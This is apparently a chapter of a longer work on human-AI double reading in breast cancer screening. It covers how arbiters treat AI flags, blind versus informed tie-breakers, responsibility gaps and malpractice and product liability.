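Other people's opinions influence experts more than the experts realise. Elmore and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), with 149 specialists who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each specialist interpreted the same 18 biopsies twice, at least a year apart. For some of the second readings, the researchers showed them a colleague's real diagnosis that was either more or less severe than their own first one.

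Specialists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to make their own more severe than those who saw none. Those who saw a milder diagnosis were 38% more likely to make theirs milder. The effect was similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, and it led some of them away from correct diagnoses. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to keep the first diagnosis from the second doctor if the aim is an independent diagnosis.

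A tie-breaker sees two opposing opinions, whose influences may partly cancel but need not be equally strong. In English breast screening, a decision to recall a woman seems to influence the next reader more than a decision not to. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covered 1.1 million women. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a colleague's recall 74.7% of the time if they could see it and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader hadn't recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her in about 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first decision. The study compared existing practices, and centres that used blinding also differed in other ways.

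### What happened when NHS readers arbitrated for an AI

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on informed tie-breaking with an AI. The researchers took the records of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London, mostly from 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. After they excluded scans the AI couldn't read and a few incomplete records, 45,602 women remained. For each woman, they compared a human arm, which used the two original readers' decisions, with an AI arm, which replaced the second reader with Google's AI.

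Earlier studies had mostly simulated what arbiters would decide. In this study, 22 qualified readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They first looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, then saw the earlier opinions without first recording a decision of their own. In the AI arm, the first reader's notes and the AI's marks appeared together, and the arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, though all had watched a ten-minute video and reviewed 100 practice cases that showed the AI's answer and the correct one.

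The AI increased the number of arbitrated cases by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The other centre already arbitrated every proposed recall, and its cases rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues still estimated that reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, because the AI replaced a reader for every woman it could assess. Their estimate assumes that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

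Those savings look slightly too high. They match the published counts only if the baseline leaves out the time the human arm spent on arbitration. With that time included, the savings are about 33% and 34%. The overall saving falls to about 31% after including the 4,354 women whose scans the AI couldn't read, which would still need two human readers. That is still large, but more experienced readers usually do the arbitration, and they may be the hardest to find.

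After arbitration, the AI arm was about as accurate as the human arm, with a sensitivity of 49.2% versus 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% versus 96.5%. Both results met the study's non-inferiority test, which required showing that the AI arm was no more than 5 percentage points worse. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that may not have been visible on the scan.

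The main expected benefit of the AI was finding some of those cancers earlier. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share still recalled after it.

| When the cancer was found in reality | Cancers | Human arm, before and after | AI arm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
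| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 44 of the 136 interval cancers, more than twice as many as the human arm. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, with 12 still flagged in the AI arm and eight in the human arm. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* notes that an arbiter can't increase the sensitivity of screening, since every disputed case already has one vote for recall, which the arbiter can only keep or cancel.

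Cancelling recalls also makes the system usable. Before arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled 11.8% of the women without cancer, and arbitration cut that to 3.2%. The reader pairs correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer. They wrongly overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or was later diagnosed with it. Arbitration therefore avoided about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer it dismissed. A service that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall would narrowly accept that ratio.

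### Why the readers dismissed correct flags

One possible explanation is that the readers didn't trust the AI, and some evidence supports this. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. In a survey at the end, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI.

But the AI had often given them a poor reason to recall the woman. Experts who weren't among the 22 readers had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of these, the AI's marks were in the wrong place. For 20 more, it had marked the cancer but also something harmless, and for four it had found one cancer but missed another. It had marked the cancer and nothing else for only 24 women. If the AI flags the left breast and the cancer is in the right, a careful arbiter will reject the mark, but the final decision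 will still count as an error.

Previous mammograms probably contributed too. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with roughly half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Google's system doesn't analyse earlier images, but a reader who sees that a suspicious area hasn't changed in three years is usually right to ignore it. But when earlier images were available, readers said the images had changed their decision almost as often in other cases as in the 93, so earlier images can't be the whole explanation.

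Some of the cancers may also have been almost impossible for a person to see. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* looked at old scans from women who later had breast cancer. Of the scans where an AI had marked the right spot two years before the diagnosis, radiologists classed 83% to 89% as normal or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. In such cases a second human may have nothing to confirm, and a blind tie-breaker would probably dismiss many of them too.

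Arbiters also dismissed warnings from human readers. The percentages in the table imply that they dismissed 13 of the 21 interval cancers flagged in the human arm, or 62%, compared with 73% in the AI arm. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study of interval cancers from 2010 to 2019, found that radiologists had discussed abnormalities in 26.1% of these women at the previous screening. They had investigated about half of that group further and found no cancer. Some of the women whom Warren's readers wrongly cleared might therefore not have been diagnosed even if the readers had recalled them.

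The study can't show how much of the loss came from knowing that the flag was the AI's, because every arbiter in the AI arm knew. Measuring this would require giving the same disputed cases to arbiters randomly assigned to be told or not told the source of the flag.

### Whether people treat an AI's opinion differently

A smaller experiment in Strasbourg did randomise what readers knew. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for all 220. They always saw the first reader's marks, which came from the AI in about half the cases and from one of five other radiologists in the rest. In half the cases, chosen separately, they also learned whether the first reader was human. The researchers drew all marks as identical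 boxes so that their appearance wouldn't reveal the source.

Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They also overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones. When first readings were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Most of this advantage came from second readers cancelling the AI's false alarms.

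This is evidence against the fear that doctors will accept whatever a machine tells them. But the same scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a radiologist had correctly marked. Knowing the source made little difference, as they dismissed seven of the 13 when they knew it and six when they didn't. Final decisions were still less accurate when the process started with the AI (80.8%) than when it started with a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers didn't catch enough of them.

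Unlike tie-breakers, the Strasbourg readers reviewed every case, including those on which they agreed with the first reader, and saw only one earlier opinion. They had no previous mammograms, and far more of the women had cancer than in ordinary screening, which can change how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in a study with many cancers flagged 59% of scans, while the original screening readers had flagged 34% of the same scans. In the Strasbourg study, the difference between knowing and not knowing the source is more reliable than the percentage for either condition, because the researchers randomly assigned whether readers knew it.

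Routine screening in Sweden suggests similar scepticism. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI read the scans of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion reviewed every case that any of them flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that the discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. The panels seem to have wanted stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag.

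They may have had a good reason. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers point out that the AI may have been flagging signs less obvious to a radiologist. Also, only 19 of the 1,886 women flagged by the AI alone, about 1%, had a cancer found. An unknown number of cancers went undetected among the women whom the panel cleared, but an arbiter who knew the 1% figure would be right to start from strong doubt. In the Bayesian calculation above, $r$ for a disputed AI positive in screening is far below the 62% in Berger's pooled data.

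A German study suggests that panels that recall more of the women flagged by AI might not find many more cancers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The readers first worked without seeing the AI's output, but the consensus panel saw it. The published totals imply that 861 women went to the panel only because the AI flagged them. The panel recalled 149 of them (17%), of whom ten had cancer. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags, compared with 10 in Sweden, although the German panel recalled a share nearly four times as large. The comparison is rough because the two programmes used different AI systems and thresholds. Still, a low recall rate for AI flags doesn't by itself prove that arbiters are dismissing cancers the AI found.

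### Whether explanations help

If tie-breakers dismiss correct AI answers because they can't see the reason for them, better explanations might help. Google's system showed Warren's readers boxes around suspicious areas, but no score or description of what it had found. Warren and colleagues suggest that the system show the type of abnormality and a confidence value for each box, use earlier images, and leave out unnecessary marks. The 93 dismissed cancers averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

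The results for people who receive AI advice are not very encouraging. Among the dermatologists in *Beyond AI advice*, seeing the AI's reasons and the relevant parts of the image did not improve accuracy over seeing its answer alone, and the tree was more accurate than both. The experiment on fake hotel reviews was the only one in which advised people did better than the tree. Their largest lead, 6.0 points, came when the researchers told them how accurate the AI was. Adding a heatmap of influential words to the AI's answer instead gave a lead of 4.1 points, though the difference between the two leads could be due to chance. The AI in that experiment was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so participants mainly needed to know that they should follow it.

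None of these people were tie-breakers. An explanation might be more useful to someone whose only job is to settle a dispute, but it would have to give them something they can check. If the AI draws a box around a faint distortion, the arbiter can look at the image again and may see what they missed. If it only reports that it is 90% confident, the arbiter has to take that on trust. The confidence figure can still be useful if someone has tested it on local cases, but an arbiter who relies on it is partly copying the AI and adds less of a second opinion.

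Explanations also can't help with a cancer that no person can see. Warren and colleagues mention sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident. That would bypass the arbiter, and *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* states that recalling women without a radiologist's involvement would be neither ethical nor legal. A better option may be to give the arbiter a third choice, such as an extra scan or an earlier appointment. The hybrid confirmation tree has only two answers, so the accuracy of this modified version would need separate testing.

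### Blind, informed or both in turn

A blind tie-breaker protects independence best, and the tree's accuracy figures apply only to this kind. Full blindness is hard to achieve, because someone who receives only disputed cases knows that one earlier answer was positive and the other negative. They may also guess which was the AI's if the AI is known for false alarms. A clinic can reduce this problem by mixing in cases on which the first human and the AI agreed. In the running example, adding one agreed case for every two disputes would raise the average number of humans per case from 1.29 to about 1.44. The extra readings would also catch a few errors that the first human and the AI both made.

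Blinding the arbiter creates a particular problem in image reading. If a blinded arbiter calls a mammogram normal, nobody can tell whether they examined the suspicious spot and dismissed it or never noticed it. An informed arbiter knows where to look, which also saves time, but their decision may depend on their opinion of AI in general.

A two-stage design is meant to keep the advantages of both blind and informed review. The tie-breaker first judges the case blind and locks in an answer. The software then reveals the two earlier answers and any marks, and the tie-breaker can change their decision but must give a reason. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes a similar practice in Scotland, where second readers start blind and can then choose to view the first reader's opinion. A third reader settles any disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested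 a two-stage tie-breaker in a dispute between a human and an AI.

The figures from *Beyond AI advice* allow a rough guess at the effect. Suppose that tie-breakers who had rejected the AI's answer changed their minds as often as advised people did, in 34% of cases when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. They would then back a correct AI in about 81% of disputes instead of 71%, but reject a wrong one in only 38% instead of 47%. The second stage would therefore raise their accuracy on disputes slightly, from 62% to about 64%, but weaken protection against the AI's mistakes. The real effect might be smaller, because the tie-breaker would also see that a colleague had agreed with them.

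That seems a reasonable trade-off for breast screening if the service limits the reasons an arbiter can change an answer. An arbiter who had called a scan normal could switch to recall if the AI's mark led them to a feature they had overlooked and could now describe, but not merely because the AI's answer was different. The service would keep both answers on file so it could later check whether the changes had led to cancers being found or only to more recalls. A colonoscopy leaves much less time to decide, so an informed tie-breaker may be the only practical kind.

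The second stage is riskier in forensic comparison. In the Mayfield case, examiners found new features in a blurred print after seeing a clear one, and learning that a colleague or an AI has declared a match could have the same effect. The tie-breaker's blind answer should therefore resolve the disagreement. Under OSAC's toolmark rules, the third examiner already records an answer before talking to the others. If the later discussion reveals a mistake, the laboratory can withdraw a match, but it shouldn't declare a new one at that stage.

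In decisions about detention, a blind reviewer should likewise assess the defendant's file before seeing the risk score or the first assessment. The score may be the most persuasive item in the file, and a reviewer who sees it first will find it hard to say what they would have thought without it. If the reviewer changes their answer from low-risk to high-risk after seeing the score, a third person should review the change. A change from high-risk to low-risk needs less scrutiny because it can't cause someone to lose their liberty.

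## Who answers for a wrong decision

Berger and colleagues claim that the hybrid confirmation tree guarantees accountability because a human approves every decision. That includes wrong decisions, and whether the person who approved one can fairly answer for it depends on what they knew and controlled. Some of the people who shaped the decision never saw the case.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a screening mammogram. The first reader sees nothing suspicious. The AI estimates her chance of cancer at 4%, below the service's threshold of 5%, so she gets the all-clear and no second human looks at her scan. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, which turns out to be cancer. Three radiologists review the scan, and two see a faint distortion where the tumour later appeared. A few months before her appointment, a manager had raised the threshold from 3% to 5% because the service was short of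 tie-breakers. At the old threshold, the AI would have flagged her scan and a tie-breaker would have examined it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result. He holds individuals responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is not always an excuse. An executive who couldn't have foreseen a particular mistake may still be responsible if they should have known that such mistakes were likely.

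### Three routes to an error

The tree can reach a wrong decision in three ways. The table shows how common each is in the running example, where humans are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time and all errors are independent.

| Route | Share of all cases | Who was wrong | Human who could have ensured the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human and AI agree | 3.0% | First human and AI | Nobody |
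| Tie-breaker wrongly sides with the AI | 2.4% | AI and tie-breaker | Tie-breaker |
| Tie-breaker wrongly overrules the AI | 3.4% | Both humans | Either human |

The last column applies a strict test from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), with the AI's answer treated as fixed. Under this test, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had a strategy that would have prevented it. A procedure is "gap-free" if at least one person passes the test however the procedure ends. The tree is not gap-free, because nobody passes when the first human and the AI agree on a wrong answer. The first reader could not have guaranteed a different outcome by flagging the woman's scan, because the tie-breaker might still have cleared her.

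That seems to let the first reader off too easily, since flagging the scan would have given the woman a good chance of a correct decision. Thompson suggests describing the outcome more precisely. Flagging the scan would have guaranteed that a second person looked at it, even though the service might still have missed the cancer. The first reader can then answer for the missing second look, provided a careful person would have flagged the scan. The later review doesn't settle whether a careful person would have done so, because the three radiologists knew the woman had cancer and one of them still saw nothing.

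The manager's decision was also a cause. The manager knew nothing about this woman, but should have known that a higher threshold would leave more cancers without a second look. That alone doesn't make the decision wrong, because any threshold misses some cancers. It matters more whether the manager had the authority to change the threshold, estimated the effect and recorded the reason. The shortage of arbiters limited the manager's options, but the manager could still have told the hospital's board what harm to expect from the change.

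The developer controlled how the AI was trained and what the hospital knew about its weaknesses. The developer would share the blame if its tests had shown that the AI often missed faint distortions and it hadn't disclosed this. The hospital chose a rule under which no second human read the cases where the AI and the first reader agreed, and it could have known roughly how many cancers a second human would find. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. First readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who didn't know the first decision, found another 82 but also recalled 612 more women. An AI in the second reader's place would catch some of those 82 cancers, though probably not all, and might catch others.

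If the errors of the first human and the AI have a correlation of 0.3, and the tie-breaker's errors are independent of both, the first human and the AI agreed on 64% of all wrong decisions instead of 34%. Most wrong decisions are then the kind for which responsibility is hardest to assign.

Responsibility looks clearer when the tie-breaker wrongly sides with the AI, because the first human was right and the tie-breaker made the final decision. The basic tree gives the first human no way to appeal. A blind tie-breaker made the mistake independently, but an informed one may have relied on the AI because the hospital displayed its answer prominently or the developer overstated its accuracy. The threshold may also have contributed, if a lower one would have made the AI agree with the first human.

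When the tie-breaker wrongly overrules the AI, both humans have made a mistake and the developer has its best defence. An informed tie-breaker may have deferred to a senior colleague. In the Scottish data in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader more experienced than themselves. The person who set the threshold may also be partly responsible, because tie-breakers learn to dismiss an AI that raises many false alarms.

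Wrongly overruling the AI is not evidence of carelessness. In the running example, the two humans overrule the AI in 13% of cases and are right in 74% of those. The hospital knew, or should have known, that the tree would sometimes let two people reject a correct answer. In all six datasets that Berger and colleagues used, the AI alone would have made fewer errors. A hospital that keeps the humans for other reasons has accepted those extra errors and can't fairly put all the blame for them on the tie-breaker.

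### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI creates a problem beyond the problem of many hands. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can justly answer for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. Normally the operator is responsible while the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither can predict what it will do.

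One of Matthias's examples was a system that diagnosed lung cancer from microscope images. In a note, he considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it, because the system was meant for places without an expert and would be unnecessary if an expert were available for every machine.

The tree shows that a machine can be useful even when experts are available, because it can replace some of their work. But the tree doesn't provide the verification Matthias had in mind. The first human never sees the AI's answer, and neither does a blind tie-breaker. When the first human and the AI agree, nobody has checked why the AI reached its conclusion. His argument is weaker for an AI that stays fixed between updates, because its developer can measure how often it misreads scans and which kinds it tends to misread,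 even without being able to predict the individual errors.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps can arise even with systems that don't learn. Berger and colleagues cite their paper to support the importance of accountability, but it makes the tree's guarantee look doubtful, because it separates four things that a human's approval might be supposed to provide:

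- **Culpability** is deserved blame. There is a gap if everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, which may be true of the missed cancer if the distortion was very faint and the threshold was reasonable.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. The first reader can explain why the scan looked normal, which is an advantage of judging without AI. Nobody may be able to explain why the AI gave it 4%.
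- **Public accountability** is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that AI moves discretion from front-line staff to technical experts and private companies. The threshold in the example was a decision about how many cancers to risk missing, and the women invited for screening had no obvious way to question it.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. A developer may think that the threshold is the hospital's concern, while the hospital assumes that the developer has checked it.

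Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around relevant human reasons and abilities. A human vote on each case is only a small part of that.

Others deny that there is a special problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can treat AI the same way if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes rather than proves that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges.

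That reply seems weaker for breast screening than for forensic work, because later diagnoses show how well readers and AI ordinarily perform. A standard of care is much harder to set without such a record.

A related view is that medicine already has the duties it needs. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals obligations that health professionals have independently of AI. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that only humans can be moral agents, and analyse human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence. On this view, the first reader owes the woman a careful reading whether the second reader is a person or a machine. This explains the reader's duty well, but it leaves open who had a duty to her to set a sensible threshold.

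*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also describes two positions in between. Tigard emphasises forward-looking, corrective responsibility, and Goetze proposes that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a system because they are morally entangled with it. Both suit the missed cancer well, because a hospital can owe the woman an explanation, an apology and a change of practice even if nobody there deserves blame.

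### When the nearest person takes the blame

People may blame someone for a wrong decision even when no one person had enough control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, and the indirect reading was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that later clogged. Newspaper headlines nonetheless blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but they weren't the only ones, and others had more control over the conditions.

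In the tree, a tie-breaker who overrules a correct AI is the person most exposed to blame, because the file shows the AI's warning and the name of the person who dismissed it. That record can be misleading. In the NHS study by Warren and colleagues, when arbiters dismissed a correct warning, the AI had often marked the wrong place. A fair inquiry would need to examine exactly what the arbiter saw, including the marks and any earlier scans.

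Fear of blame could also change decisions. If tie-breakers come to believe that siding with the AI is safer for their careers, they will probably do it more often. If they always did, the tree would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone, even though a human would still have approved every decision.

Green (2021) makes a similar criticism of the law in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policy documents and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as these policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Vendors and agencies can then shift accountability onto front-line staff.

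The first flaw applies only partly to the tree, because the first human judges the case instead of supervising the AI. It applies more directly to an informed tie-breaker. The second flaw applies fully, since a hospital or court could point to the human's approval as proof that its system is safe. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the human role works, and to obtain public approval before using it. A screening service that followed this approach would publish how many cancers it expected to miss at 3% and at 5% before changing the threshold.

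People's own sense of responsibility also depends on having a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, some participants could choose from six actions, while the software disabled all but four, two or one for others. Participants with only one action left felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

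Both humans in the tree can choose between two answers, which on this evidence should be enough. But a tie-breaker who needs a manager's permission to overrule the AI, or who has used up a monthly quota of recalls, has much less of a choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which give someone formal responsibility but little power to prevent harm. Their participants were not professionals and the drone wasn't real, so the effect may differ in size in hospitals.

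### Whether a backstop makes people careless

The first human doesn't know, when locking in an answer, whether it will be final. In the running example it is final 71% of the time. If the first human is right with probability $a$ and the other figures stay the same, the tree's accuracy is

$$0.68 + 0.29a.$$

A person working alone who becomes 10 percentage points less accurate makes 10 more errors per 100 cases. The same decline in the first human adds only about three errors, because the AI and the tie-breaker correct most of the extra mistakes. This protection also gives the first human less reason to be careful. If their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, cases where they and the AI agree on a wrong answer rise from 3% to 4.5% of the total, and cases the tie-breaker decides rise from 29% to 36%.

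Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because they are working in a team. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this with simulated mammograms, in which people searched for the letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. When inspectors couldn't see each other's marks, neither position showed any sign of loafing. People working alone found an average of 3.6 of the nine targets per block of images, first inspectors found 4.5 and second inspectors found 4.1, but these differences could be due to chance.

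In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, though this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people inspected images of metal parts for cracks and other flaws, and those who expected a second inspection found as many as those who didn't.

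These results are reassuring about the first human, who also works without seeing anyone else's answer. In the experiments a second check always took place, whereas in the tree it happens only after a disagreement, so the first human should have even less reason to relax. But the experiments lasted about an hour and used mostly students. A radiologist who works with a highly accurate AI for years might behave differently.

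Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention when they can see a reliable machine's output. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the rest believed that a robot had already checked the boards and marked any defects. The robot's marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot.

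The two groups spent similar amounts of time, searched similar areas and reported feeling equally responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who checked after the robot were looking without paying full attention. If so, a hospital can't detect the problem by timing its readers or asking them whether they are being careful. The result is another reason, besides protecting independence, to hide the AI's output from the first human.

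Pay can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who can either check an AI's output or submit it unchanged. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the result, the cost of getting any effort from them grows without limit as the AI improves, because unchecked output is almost always right. The first human in the tree has no AI answer to copy, and the software stores their answer separately. A hospital can therefore judge them by comparing that answer with later diagnoses, instead of by the team's final decision. In screening, this requires many known cancers, because missed cancers barely change overall accuracy.

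### One missed cancer under four schemes

An organisation could make a named person responsible for each decision. For the woman in the example, the obvious choice is the first reader. She would have someone to ask about her scan, and the reader could explain why it had looked normal. But the reader didn't set the threshold and, if unsure, had no way to request a second look except by calling the scan positive. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for being responsible on paper without the authority to intervene. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting first readers refer any scan to a second human. It could instead name the clinical director, who has power over the threshold but never looked at the scan.

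Alternatively, the hospital could answer for everything as an institution. The woman wouldn't need to work out whether the reader, the manager or the software had failed, and the hospital has the most power to compensate her and change the procedure. Thompson objects that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. A reader who examined the scan carefully would be treated the same as a manager who changed the threshold without looking at any evidence, so neither would have much reason to behave differently next time.

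A third scheme divides responsibility by role. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes a version for medicine called shared responsibilization. In the example, the reader would answer for how carefully they read the scan, the manager for the evidence behind the new threshold, the developer for accurate information about the AI's weaknesses, and the hospital for staffing and for telling the woman what had happened. No tie-breaker would be responsible, because the case never reached one.

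This scheme fits what each person knew and controlled better than the first two do. Its weakness is that everyone might have done their job properly and the woman would still have an undetected cancer. Thompson accepts that some harm will remain after an organisation has assigned all the individual blame it fairly can. He would appoint people to monitor the organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that they can be held to account if they ignore a known defect. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict. In a screening service, such a person could have asked how many women with scores between 3% and 5% later had cancer.

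The fourth scheme is no-fault compensation, which pays for certain kinds of harm without proof that anyone was to blame. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The woman could receive help without showing that the reader was careless or the threshold unreasonable, and staff would have less reason to hide what happened. A fund would still need to define which missed cancers qualify, since many are not visible on the original scan.

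Compensation doesn't explain the error, however, and an inquiry that avoids blame may not explain it well either. Thompson criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to judge the individuals who made the key decisions. One of its chairs later said a list of "bad actors" would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks an account that judges no one is a poor guide for future officials, because it doesn't show what anyone should have done differently.

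For this woman, a combination of the schemes would work better than any of them alone. The fund would pay her without waiting for a finding of fault. One named clinician, with access to the AI's score and the threshold's history, would explain the decision to her. A separate review would judge the reader, the manager, the developer and the hospital by their roles. If it found that the reader had taken reasonable care but that nobody had estimated the effect of moving the threshold, the manager and the hospital should answer for that, even though only the reader's name is on her scan.

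## Malpractice and product liability in medicine

The woman whose cancer the first reader and the AI both missed could seek compensation in two main ways. A negligence claim, usually called malpractice in medical care, requires proof that someone was careless. A product liability claim against the AI's developer concerns whether the product was defective, and in many legal systems she could win it without proving carelessness.

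### What a negligence claim requires

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe a framework that American and German law share. The patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Duty is rarely disputed, and even a radiologist who never meets the patient owes her care when reading her scan. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States a jury usually decides whether the doctor met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. In England a judge decides, and a doctor usually meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support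 the doctor's actions and that opinion has a logical basis.

Missing a cancer is therefore not negligent in itself. If one of three radiologists still sees nothing on the scan after learning that the woman had cancer, the first reader has a good defence.

Causation is harder to prove in a hybrid confirmation tree than when one doctor decides alone. English courts and most American ones ask whether the patient would, more likely than not, have avoided the harm if the doctor had been careful. If the first reader and the AI both miss a woman's cancer, she has to show more than that a careful reader would have spotted it, because spotting it would only have sent the scan to a tie-breaker. She also has to show that the tie-breaker would probably have recalled her, and that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her treatment or survival. In the human arm of the NHS study by Warren and colleagues,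 arbiters dismissed 62% of the interval cancers that a reader had flagged, which would count against her. But if the sign on her scan was clear enough that missing it was careless, a tie-breaker would have been more likely than average to confirm it.

Now suppose the AI flags the cancer but the first reader and the tie-breaker both miss it. If the first reader had flagged it too, the hospital would have recalled the patient without further review under the basic tree. So it is easier to prove that the first reader's mistake caused the harm when the AI caught the cancer than when the AI also missed it.

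The tie-breaker owes the patient the same duty and makes the final decision, so causation is simpler. The care required depends on what they could see. A blind tie-breaker has to read the scan competently, while an informed one also has to look properly at any place the AI marked. The tie-breaker's defence is stronger if the AI marked the wrong breast.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example by raising the threshold without estimating how many cancers that would leave unreviewed. In the United States many radiologists work for separate practices, so the hospital may not have to pay for their mistakes. A developer can be negligent too, perhaps by hiding poor test results, but a patient would struggle to prove this without the company's internal documents.

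### Why a recorded disagreement matters

If a radiologist working alone misses a cancer, the defence can argue that nobody would have seen it. That argument is harder to make when the file shows that an AI or a colleague flagged the scan at the time. Tie-breakers always have this problem, because they are called only when one of the two earlier answers was positive and the other was negative. Whenever they wrongly clear a patient, the patient's lawyer can point to the person or system that got it right.

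When a radiologist misses a cancer, an AI's flag is weaker evidence of negligence than a colleague's flag. The standard of care depends on what a careful doctor would have seen, and AI systems sometimes mark cancers in places that radiologists consider normal even when they look back at them. A colleague's flag is better evidence that a human could have spotted the cancer, but jurors may treat the two flags alike.

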